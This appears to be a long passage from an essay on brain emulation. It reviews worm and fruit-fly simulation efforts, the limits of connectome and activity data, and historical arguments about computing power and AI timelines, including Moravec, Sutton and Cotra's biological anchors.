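Modellers have had to fill in these numbers by other means. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University simulated the circuits that control the worm's movement. The team used machine learning to find values that made the model respond to a poke as a real worm would, but the model did little else.

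OpenWorm, an open-source project started in 2011, aimed to simulate the whole worm. It connected a model of the nervous system to a physical model of the body, and the simulated worm can crawl. But signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot sense the effects of its movements. Researchers had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project estimated others from related channels in other species. According to Asterisk, a lack of data has kept OpenWorm from making substantial progress in the past ten years.

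David Dalrymple's Nemaload project at MIT tried to collect the missing data. He planned to use optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to disturb living worms' brains many thousands of times and record how they responded. In 2011, he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. Neurons' activity became much easier to see with fluorescent proteins that appeared between 2013 and 2015 and that glow when calcium enters an active cell.

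The most complete recent model, BAAIWorm (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), includes the sensory feedback from body to neurons that OpenWorm lacked. It has 136 of the worm's neurons, divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. These neurons drive a body with 96 muscles through a simulated fluid. The simulated worm moves toward a chemical attractant in a zigzag, much as real worms do.

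BAAIWorm still relies heavily on fitted values. The team checked its single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. An optimisation program then set synapse properties so that the correlations in activity between pairs of simulated neurons roughly matched those between real ones. The program was not constrained by the neurotransmitters each neuron is known to use, so a synapse that inhibits in the worm could excite in the model. The mean squared error in the correlations was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This measures how well the model fits data used to build it, and the only behaviour tested was the zigzag.

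### Why recordings leave many models possible

Fitting a model to recordings would supply the missing numbers if only one set of numbers matched. Usually many sets do. Suppose the activity of neuron C is a weighted sum of the activity of neurons A and B:

C = a × A + b × B.

If B is always twice as active as A in the recordings, and C is always four times as active as A, then a + 2b = 4. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and the table shows four of them.

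| a | b | C during normal activity | C when an experimenter silences B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 × A | 4 × A |
| 2 | 1 | 4 × A | 2 × A |
| 0 | 2 | 4 × A | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 4 × A | 6 × A |

All four models fit the recordings perfectly, although B has no effect on C in the first and inhibits C in the last. More recordings of the same kind, however long, would not help distinguish the models, but silencing B once would distinguish all four.

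Some of this freedom is harmless, because if two sets of values led to the same activity in every situation, an emulation could use either. But a model may match its recordings and still behave wrongly when simulating an animal that is hungry, injured or learning something new.

In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded. They covered 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the possible pairs in the animal, counting each direction separately. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, some of which act within seconds, and a recent study identified 461 pairings between neuropeptides and the receptors they activate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation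 accounts for neuropeptides, so even perfect measurements of every synapse would leave existing models incomplete.

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict neural activity without modeling the biology. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms, and their networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data reduced the best-scaling network's error by a factor of 1.57. Extending the predictions to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, 30 times as many as they had. Such a network might help to test an emulation, but it would not be an emulation itself, because it isn't designed to reproduce the causes of the activity.

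The failure so far to emulate the worm does not show that the necessary data are unobtainable. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, and OpenWorm was a loose collaboration rather than a large, centrally funded project. According to the essay in Asterisk, faster microscopes and better fluorescent proteins have now made a worm simulation possible, given recordings from thousands of animals. The worm is also unusual in that many of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes and it relies heavily on signalling outside synapses, so some of the difficulties in emulating it may be less severe in other animals.

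### A whole-brain model of the fruit fly

The fruit fly's connectome is much better than the worm's was when OpenWorm began. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult female's brain. Correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned this map into a model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They had almost no data on individual synapses, so they calculated the strength of each connection as

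strength = sign × number of synapses × W.

The sign is positive for a neuron that excites others and negative for one that inhibits them. It comes from earlier predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. W is a single number for the entire brain, so a neuron with 12 synapses onto another has four times the effect of one with three.

Shiu's team fitted only one value, W. When a fly tastes sugar, sensory neurons trigger a pathway that makes a motor neuron called MN9 extend the fly's feeding tube. The team set W so that activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second drove MN9 to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

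They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Most of the tests concerned feeding and antennal cleaning. One new prediction was that a little-known group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported it. A companion study used the model to help identify two ways walking flies stop.

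These results are good evidence that wiring constrains function. The team calibrated W on the feeding circuit, and many of the tests also came from that circuit. But a single number could not have encoded 149 correct answers, so most of the information must have come from the connectome.

However, the predictions mostly concern which neurons respond when an experimenter activates a particular group, and the model leaves out much of what a fly's brain does:

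- Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas a real brain is always active. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no visible effect, so the model can miss much of what inhibition does.
- It treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as ordinary excitatory signals, although they can change how whole circuits respond.
- It has no electrical contacts between neurons, because the connectome did not include them.
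- Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn.

Shiu has called his model extremely simplified, according to an essay in Asterisk, and the essayist does not consider it a true simulation of a fly's brain. But it includes nearly all the brain's neurons and an accurate wiring map, so it comes closer than any worm model to the minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define. Shiu co-wrote that definition and holds equity in Eon Systems, a company that has built on his model.

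Other fly researchers have estimated more of the missing values. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons of the visual system, kept the measured wiring, and trained the remaining values until the network could detect motion in film clips. Many of the model's neurons then responded as their counterparts do in experiments on flies, including those that prefer one direction of movement. The result depended strongly on having the correct wiring and signs. The method requires knowing what a circuit is for, which is easier for motion vision than for most of the brain.

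Cowley and colleagues (2024) used silencing experiments instead. They recorded the courtship of 459 pairs of flies, silencing one of 23 types of visual neuron in each experimental group. When they trained their model on data from one of these groups, they switched off the unit corresponding to the silenced neuron type. The trained model's units had a 35% correlation with activity in real neurons that was not used in training.

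Connectomes could also make such experiments more efficient. A brain with 140,000 neurons has about 2 × 10^10 possible pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of them, or roughly two million, share a synapse, and Pospisil and colleagues (2024) propose measuring only those. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which was not true for many pairs in the worm.

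### Flies with simulated bodies

Models of a fly's body have advanced separately from models of its brain. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly body with 102 degrees of freedom and simulated the air around it. The model walked and flew along the paths of real flies, but an ordinary artificial neural network controlled it.

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had connected a brain to such a body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly" and claimed 91% behavioural accuracy. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published code for a brain model based on Shiu's paper but had not released the new part, the connection to the body. The 91% figure matches Shiu's result, which came from a model without a body. If that is its source, the figure does not measure how accurately the simulated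 fly behaves.

Two scientists who spoke to The Verge wanted more evidence, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said Eon's blog post was not enough to validate its claims. Alexander Bates, a neurobiologist at Harvard, had expected a detailed account of the whole method. Andregg said Eon believed the fly was conscious in a limited way, but the published model provides no way to test this.

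The FlyWire map covers the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs and wings. A model based on FlyWire alone therefore has to use something other than measured wiring to turn the brain's signals into steps.

A newer connectome, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord (about 166,000 neurons), fills this gap. Its release prompted a wave of online demonstrations in September 2026, in which programmers claimed to have connected the fly's brain to a robot and to video games such as *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* model had been trained on a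 single track, made little use of its visual input, and could not play other tracks.

The dispute is about where the behaviour originates. A programmer can place a trainable network between the connectome and the body, and a flexible enough network may learn to produce the behaviour almost regardless of what the connectome does. A useful check would be to repeat the training with randomly shuffled wiring. If the fly with shuffled wiring walked just as well, researchers could infer little about the real wiring from the walking.

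Academic groups are testing how much the wiring can do. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome as the structure of the controller. Signals enter through the fly's sensory neurons, pass through its internal neurons and leave through its output neurons. This gives the wiring a larger role than a separate trained controller would, but walking well would still not show that each simulated neuron behaves like its counterpart. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survived when engineered actuators moved the body, but coordination needed stand-ins. It cites another 2026 study that separates behaviours that emerge from the connectome from those that do not.

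Hardware has not held this research back. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes running the FlyWire connectome on Intel's neuromorphic chips, and *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reconfigurable chip.

### The cost of measuring a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. They put the cost of reconstructing the wiring at about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map, in 2025 dollars, and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the wiring of a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion. Doing the same for a human's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, about 180 times the estimated cost of the Colossus 2 data centre.

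Imaging alone is slow. A mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres, at a resolution of 10 nanometres, contains 5 × 10^17 voxels. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each recording 200 million voxels per second around the clock, would need about four years to image it. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. Eon says it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder. Imaging the brain in that time would take 40 microscopes and leave no time to trace the neurons.

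Tracing is difficult because small errors accumulate. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if each slice is 20 nanometres thick. If a program had a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing the axon at each image, it would follow the whole length about 37% of the time. People have to find and correct the mistakes, and correcting the local branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex takes about 40 hours. They have fully checked about 2% of the neurons in the largest reconstructed piece of mouse brain, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex.

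Recordings of activity cover even less of the larger brains. The table shows the position in late 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded together | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About ten, from different individuals | About half | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish | Imaged, with corrections unfinished | About 80% of the brain | 1–4 |
| Fruit fly | Complete | Upper third of the brain | 8–12 |
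| Mouse | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, or 1–2% | 2 |

Spikes last about a millisecond, so these recordings show only a blurred trace of them. Most sessions last minutes or hours. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but in at most a few thousand neurons at once.

Better connectomes will not make up for the lack of complete recordings of neural activity. Researchers can map connections by slicing dead tissue and imaging it for as long as they like, but they have to record activity in an intact, living brain, and current optical methods reach less than a millimetre into it. Complete recordings are therefore plausible for worms, flies and young fish, but not for a mouse or a human.

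For mammals, researchers would have to infer what each neuron does from how it looks. Some evidence suggests this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that larger ones were reliably stronger. Expansion microscopy, which makes tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, can also label the proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. But to learn how structure relates to function, researchers need data on both from the same animals, and such datasets are very rare.

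### Two large projects

Two European projects had ambitions for brain simulation that far exceeded the available data. One, the Blue Brain Project, began in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL with an IBM supercomputer. In 2009, its leader, Henry Markram, told a TED audience that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015, his team published a detailed model of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. An algorithm placed the synapses using statistics from many animals. The project ended in 2024 without a model of a whole human brain.

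Markram also led the Human Brain Project in its early years. According to Asterisk, he secured about 1 billion euros for it from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain. Many neuroscientists thought the plan unrealistic, and hundreds signed an open letter of protest in 2014. The project changed its leadership and turned towards shared research tools. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, but it left behind EBRAINS, a collection of brain atlases, databases and simulation software.

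Both projects produced useful work, mainly simulator code, equations and average data. For instance, Blue Brain's program for fitting neuron models to electrical recordings made the method easier for other laboratories to use. But neither project supplied the details of any individual brain, and neither do the human-scale simulations that other groups have since run on bigger computers.

### How computing could still help

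Defenders of the hardware argument can reply that computing helps to produce the missing data. In the first complete images of an adult fly's brain, people took 11.2 hours to trace each neuron. By 2021, automated tracing had cut this to 19 minutes of human correction, a 35-fold reduction. Januszewski and colleagues (2025) report that an AI system called PATHFINDER speeds up correction another 84-fold on high-quality images. If the same speedup applied to the mouse neurons that take 40 hours each, each would take about half an hour. The result comes from a preprint and may not hold for other tissue or microscopes.

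Computing also speeds up fitting. Newer simulators can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the match with a recording, then adjust all the parameters together, as in training an AI model. For a large brain, fitting could take far more computing than running the finished model, so a computer fast enough to run an emulation could be too slow to create one. A fairly simple mouse-brain model needs 5 to 10 petaflop/s. If fitting it required 100,000 runs of a ten-minute recording, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would be 3 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly five to eleven months for LineShine at its HPCG speed.

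But more fitting cannot distinguish between models that match the available recordings equally well. In the example of neurons A, B and C, a faster computer would find more pairs of weights that fit, but someone would still have to silence B to distinguish between them. Faster tracing has a similar limit, because even a perfect map of the synapses would leave out the neuropeptides and most of the neurons' membrane properties.

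AI might eventually learn to predict those properties from structure, which would reduce the need for new measurements. An early test of whether training on one animal helps with another was discouraging. A network trained on about 1.4 hours of activity from a larval zebrafish's brain made no better predictions when it was first trained on data from two other fish. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this is a single result on a new benchmark. The network also had no information about the fish's wiring, and having it might make it easier to transfer knowledge between animals.

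Hardware would remain an obstacle for mammals even with complete data. A worm or fly model fits on one chip, but memory capacity and the links between chips would limit a human-scale model.

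## Does more computing power make the software for intelligence easier to find?

Computers fast enough to simulate a worm have not led to an emulation of one. In much of AI, however, better programs have followed faster machines. Several authors have concluded from this that researchers with enough computing power will find the software for intelligence. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments, search through more candidate solutions, and train programs on examples instead of writing every rule by hand.

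### The case that software follows hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) concluded from thirty years of work on robot vision that more computing power makes the software for intelligence easier to find. A computer running at 1 MIPS could track a white line, one at 10 MIPS could follow a complex patch of grey, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code that programmers had refined by hand. At 100 MIPS, the programs weighed so many possibilities, with so many adjustable numbers, that learning from examples set the numbers better than a programmer could. Similarly, machines that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, but later ones learned unusual typefaces from samples.

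Moravec also attributed AI's slow start to a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept working at about 1 MIPS. Their budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper, and they moved from machines costing millions of dollars to $10,000 workstations. After 1990, the power available to a single AI program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

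Computer chess was an exception, because computer companies lent their best machines to it for publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. Moravec credited the progress of chess programs to a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

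One of his examples of how speed helps is a program called EQP, which in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS, it would have taken almost five years, and few researchers would have let an experiment run that long without knowing whether it would succeed.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, agreed that weak hardware explained AI's early failures. He added that a brain-like learning system needs a few learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and cameras and microphones could supply the input. The initial structure was harder to provide, because if every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, programmers would have to reproduce the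 results of a very long evolution.

Bostrom thought this unlikely, because the cortex is adaptable. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Moravec made a related argument that learning must supply most of the detail, because a human has about 100 billion neurons but only a few billion bits of genome, too few to specify each connection.

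Twenty years later, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made the case from the history of AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, described a recurring pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the task into a program, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Eventually a more general method overtook it by using much more computing. He named search, which tries many possibilities, and learning as two methods that keep improving as computing grows. He thought researchers kept missing this because they planned as if their computers would never get faster.

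The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in the essay *A Better Lesson*, that people were still using their ingenuity, but on different parts of the problem. Human designers chose the structure of image-recognition networks, and human workers labelled the pictures used to train them. Sutton concedes part of this when he says that modern vision systems still build in convolution. His examples show that computing can replace a great deal of hand-written knowledge, but they are all tasks that a computer can score many times over, such as winning a game or transcribing a word correctly.

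### Hardware that waited for software

Bostrom's later postscripts provide a small test of the argument. In October 2005, he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, passing Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for a human brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

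Part of the explanation is that Moravec's figure is for running a finished mind, and producing one by learning could take far more computation. A brain that performs 10^14 operations per second for 30 years performs about 10^23 in total, and Blue Gene/L would have taken twelve years to perform that many.

But the breakthrough that began the current era of AI needed much less. In 2012, a University of Toronto team trained AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly half an hour at Blue Gene/L's speed. The hardware had therefore existed since 2005, but researchers then lacked ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and had little reason to believe that a large trained network would work so well.

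AlexNet trained on two gaming graphics cards for less than a week. This supports a narrower version of Moravec's claim, in which the important date is when ordinary researchers can afford to experiment freely, because even a fast supercomputer does little for AI software if it is reserved for physics.

Bostrom was right that learning would replace hand-coding but wrong about the method. He expected backpropagation, which works out how each connection contributed to an error, to work only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He thought neuroscience might supply better learning rules by about 2012, but researchers still do not agree on how the brain learns. Instead, more computing power made it possible to use backpropagation to train AlexNet and the much larger networks that followed.

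### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period of extremely rapid change that begins once machines surpass human intelligence. He expected it by 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that the software would come much later, though they did not dispute that fast enough hardware would exist.

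AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* explains why Allen and Greaves thought human-level software would not arrive by 2045. It would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch, and they expected none of these to succeed in time. They argued that brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries such as long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses. Duplicating a brain also requires knowing how its parts behave, which they compared to needing more than a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy to simulate its flight. They thought AI research was not improving exponentially either.

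They called the main obstacle the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their description of neuroscience, where "the more we learn, the more we realize there is to know". Because a brain has a finite number of neurons, they expected this obstacle to ease eventually, but not in the foreseeable future.

Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only Kurzweil's 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He argued that the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be. With its repetitions compressed, the genome comes to about 50 million bytes, less than many commercial programs. He also denied that software improves slowly. On one standard optimisation problem, solution times had fallen 43 million-fold in fifteen years, about 1,000-fold from faster processors and 43,000-fold from better algorithms.

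The genome argument has little bearing on emulation, because an adult's memories and skills are in synapses that experience has changed, and no genome records them. Even for AI, a short description can be very hard to work out. The genome, for example, specifies a brain only through the chemistry of a growing embryo. The optimisation example is better evidence that algorithms can improve quickly, but mathematicians could state that problem exactly and time every solution, while nobody had a comparable way to measure progress in understanding the brain.

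According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil and Allen disagreed mainly about how fast the understanding needed for software grows. Kurzweil expected it to keep pace with hardware. AI Impacts found too little evidence in Allen's article to settle the matter and wanted comparable measures of progress in AI and brain science.

Fifteen years later, Allen and Greaves have been largely right about duplicating brains, as the work on worms and flies shows. They were wrong about AI built from scratch, or at least about the reason they gave. *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that collects such arguments, quotes their premise that the software requires a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". Engineers still lack such an understanding, both of people and of the AI systems they build, but they have trained systems that write programs, translate languages and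 prove theorems.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, used estimates of the brain's computing power to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She defined transformative AI as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected when someone could afford the training, allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets.

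Each "anchor" is a biological quantity that might indicate the size of the training job.

- The lifetime anchor takes the computing a brain does while a person grows up. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s over 10^9 seconds, about 30 years, gives 10^24 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor adds up the computing in all nervous systems since the first ones appeared. Most of it belongs to tiny animals such as worms. At roughly 10^25 FLOP/s for about a billion years, the total is around 10^41 FLOP.
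- The genome anchor assumes a system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Each trial of these numbers takes a long time, because evolution learns whether a genome works only after an animal has lived with it. Cotra's estimate is about 10^33 FLOP.
- The three neural-network anchors assume an artificial network that uses somewhat more computing than the brain, about 10^16 FLOP/s. They use trends in machine learning to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs.

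The neural-network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes a moment, while judging a business plan may take a year. The training requirement is

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

With about 10^14 examples, a horizon of 30 seconds requires 10^16 × 30 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^31 FLOP. A horizon a thousand times longer, about eight hours, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and a horizon of about a year requires 3 × 10^37 FLOP.

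The table uses these round values for the neural-network anchors. The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each anchor was to be the right guide.

| Anchor | Training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, seconds to minutes | 3 × 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, weeks to years | 3 × 10^37 | 15% |
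| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low. She gave the lifetime anchor a low weight partly because training runs already used almost that much computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from the same year, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a third of the lifetime total, and was nowhere near transformative.

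Cotra's median date for affordable transformative AI was around 2050, but in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, an even wider range than that between the roadmap's spiking and chemical models. Most of the anchors' range comes from uncertainty about how a machine would learn, so a perfect measurement of the brain's FLOP/s would have narrowed it only a little.

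### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) He argued that brains and machines use computing so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help estimate how much the other needs.

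Yudkowsky compared computing power to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use power in different ways to produce thought. He thought the same applies to arithmetic operations. Evolution and machine learning also search for designs in very different ways, so the number of steps one took does not predict the number the other will take.

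He also objected that the computing requirement depends on which algorithms exist, and that nobody in 2020 could know what researchers would invent next. He thought that assuming algorithms improve smoothly hides this uncertainty. Finally, he pointed to an old joke that forecasts always put AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's median forecast did.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors set rough bounds and were never meant to pinpoint a date. He considered them useful for assessing claims that human-level AI must be centuries away, because they suggest that society may be able to afford even very large training jobs within decades. Other defenders disputed Yudkowsky's treatment of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* as a failed prediction of AI by 2010. They read the book as predicting that personal computers would have human-equivalent computing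 power in about 40 years, or around 2028.

The electricity comparison also goes too far. Researchers had found that language models' prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as training computation increases over many orders of magnitude, and no such curve relates a computer's ability to its wattage. But the curve does not show the point at which a system equals a person. Cotra's method took that point from biology, and Yudkowsky's objection to this step still holds. If a brain learns from 10^24 operations, then some method works with that many, but this does not show whether engineers have found it.

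Later events partly support the anchors. AI became useful across many kinds of work with training runs of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, far below five of the six anchors but far above the 10^17 or 10^18 that AlexNet needed. The lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave the least weight, was the closest to this range.

### When a training run exceeds a lifetime

Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run in 2025 was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. This is about 500 times the lifetime total of 10^24 FLOP.

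If 10^15 FLOP/s is right, a shortage of total arithmetic can't explain why such a system lacks some human ability. The explanation must lie in the learning method, the data, the way the network uses its computing, or the head start that evolution gives a newborn brain. The lifetime calculation gets that head start for nothing, since it begins at birth. It is also only as reliable as the figure for the brain:

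| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | Total over 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times too little |

Carlsmith's mechanistic range covers the first three rows. Throughout that range, the training run uses more computation than a brain does in a lifetime. Someone who believes that emulating dendrites takes the computing power of deep networks could still say that machines are far behind the brain.

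The system has not necessarily learned as much as 500 people. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, so the models were trained on roughly 100,000 times as much language. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which a word count leaves out, but they still learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text. A training run may need its extra arithmetic mainly because a model needs trillions of words to learn what a person learns from far fewer.

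A big training run also doesn't show that anyone could run an emulation. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP has enough operations to simulate almost 16 years of brain activity at the roadmap's spiking level, which needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but only about 14 hours at the compartment level. Both figures assume that a brain model could use the hardware as efficiently as AI training does, and no large brain simulation has come close.

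### What the trained systems can do

Tests of ability are more direct evidence about AI than comparisons of total computing power. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since moved on to research mathematics and to programming jobs that take a skilled person many hours. One of the tasks Carlsmith used to define matching a brain was writing code to solve a described problem.

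The abilities of AI systems remain uneven. They make mistakes that a competent person would catch, and in open-ended research people still choose the questions and check the answers. Physical skills have come more slowly. Moravec anticipated this pattern, picturing human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power gradually floods. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He put these last abilities on the peaks because evolution has been improving them for far longer. Conversation seems to be an exception to his ordering, since language models became fluent before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. The huge supply of written text is a likely cause, because there is no equally large record of people physically doing housework.

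The successes show that a machine can acquire many intellectual skills without a model of any brain. The failures are harder to interpret because, without a reliable estimate of the brain's computing power, nobody can tell whether a missing ability needs a larger network, a better method or different data. Adding computing power has often been the cheapest way to find out, which is one reason companies keep doing it.

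### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computing a program needs each year to reach the same test score. Estimates for language models range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mostly because the estimates measure different things.

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, and found that the computing needed for a given result halved about every eight months, a little under a 3-fold improvement a year. The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis of what he called catch-up progress. He compared the first model to reach a certain level on broader tests with the later models that reached it with the least computing. Later developers can train on a stronger model's outputs and already know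 that the goal is achievable. His number therefore measures how quickly the computing needed to match an existing ability falls, and probably overstates how fast the best systems improve through algorithms alone.

The difference greatly affects forecasts. Suppose a system takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. If requirements fall 3-fold a year, training an equally good one would take a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP after five years and eight months, or after 18 months if they fall 60-fold a year. Cotra assumed that requirements would halve every two to three years, which is a fall of at most 1.4-fold a year. Even the 3-fold estimate is well above that, so using it in her method would have given earlier dates.

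More computing power also seems to help people find better algorithms. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual innovations removed or replaced to see how much each had contributed. Most of the total gain came from changes whose benefit grows with scale, especially the switch to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. These changes would have brought modest gains on a small computer, so researchers without large machines would have had little reason to prefer them, which is the effect Moravec described.

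Brain emulation can gain much less from this kind of progress, because an emulation has to preserve the brain's causal structure at the chosen level of detail, even if the arithmetic is simplified. An AI developer can change anything inside a network as long as it scores better. For example, removing nine tenths of the connections improves an AI system if the score holds up, but doing the same to an emulation might remove the person's memories.

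### Capable AI is not evidence that emulation is near

The argument that software follows hardware works where a computer can test its own attempts. A Go program can learn from millions of games because the rules determine who won, and a language model is trained by comparing each prediction with the actual next word. An emulation has to be tested against measurements of one particular brain, and researchers still lack most of those measurements. AI's progress is therefore weak evidence that emulation is close, although supporters of emulation sometimes cite it.

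Sutton's lesson is even an argument against copying the brain. He advised researchers to stop building in the contents of minds and to build only the methods that discover them. The systems that followed this advice contain very little neuroscience. Their success shows that engineers did not need an emulation, but it does not show how hard an emulation is to make.

AI helps indirectly, by tracing neurons in microscope images and fitting models to recordings. Very capable AI might also design better experiments. But someone would still have to fix, slice, stain and image real tissue, and would want to test the whole procedure on a mouse before trying it on a person. These steps take months even with unlimited intelligence and money. Current methods also destroy the brain being scanned, so a mistake could not be corrected afterwards.

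### Would anyone run an emulation if AI were cheaper?

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy in which emulated people do nearly all the work, because emulation arrives before AI of similar ability. In 2026, some sceptics argued that such AI will arrive first and that emulations will then be unable to compete with it.

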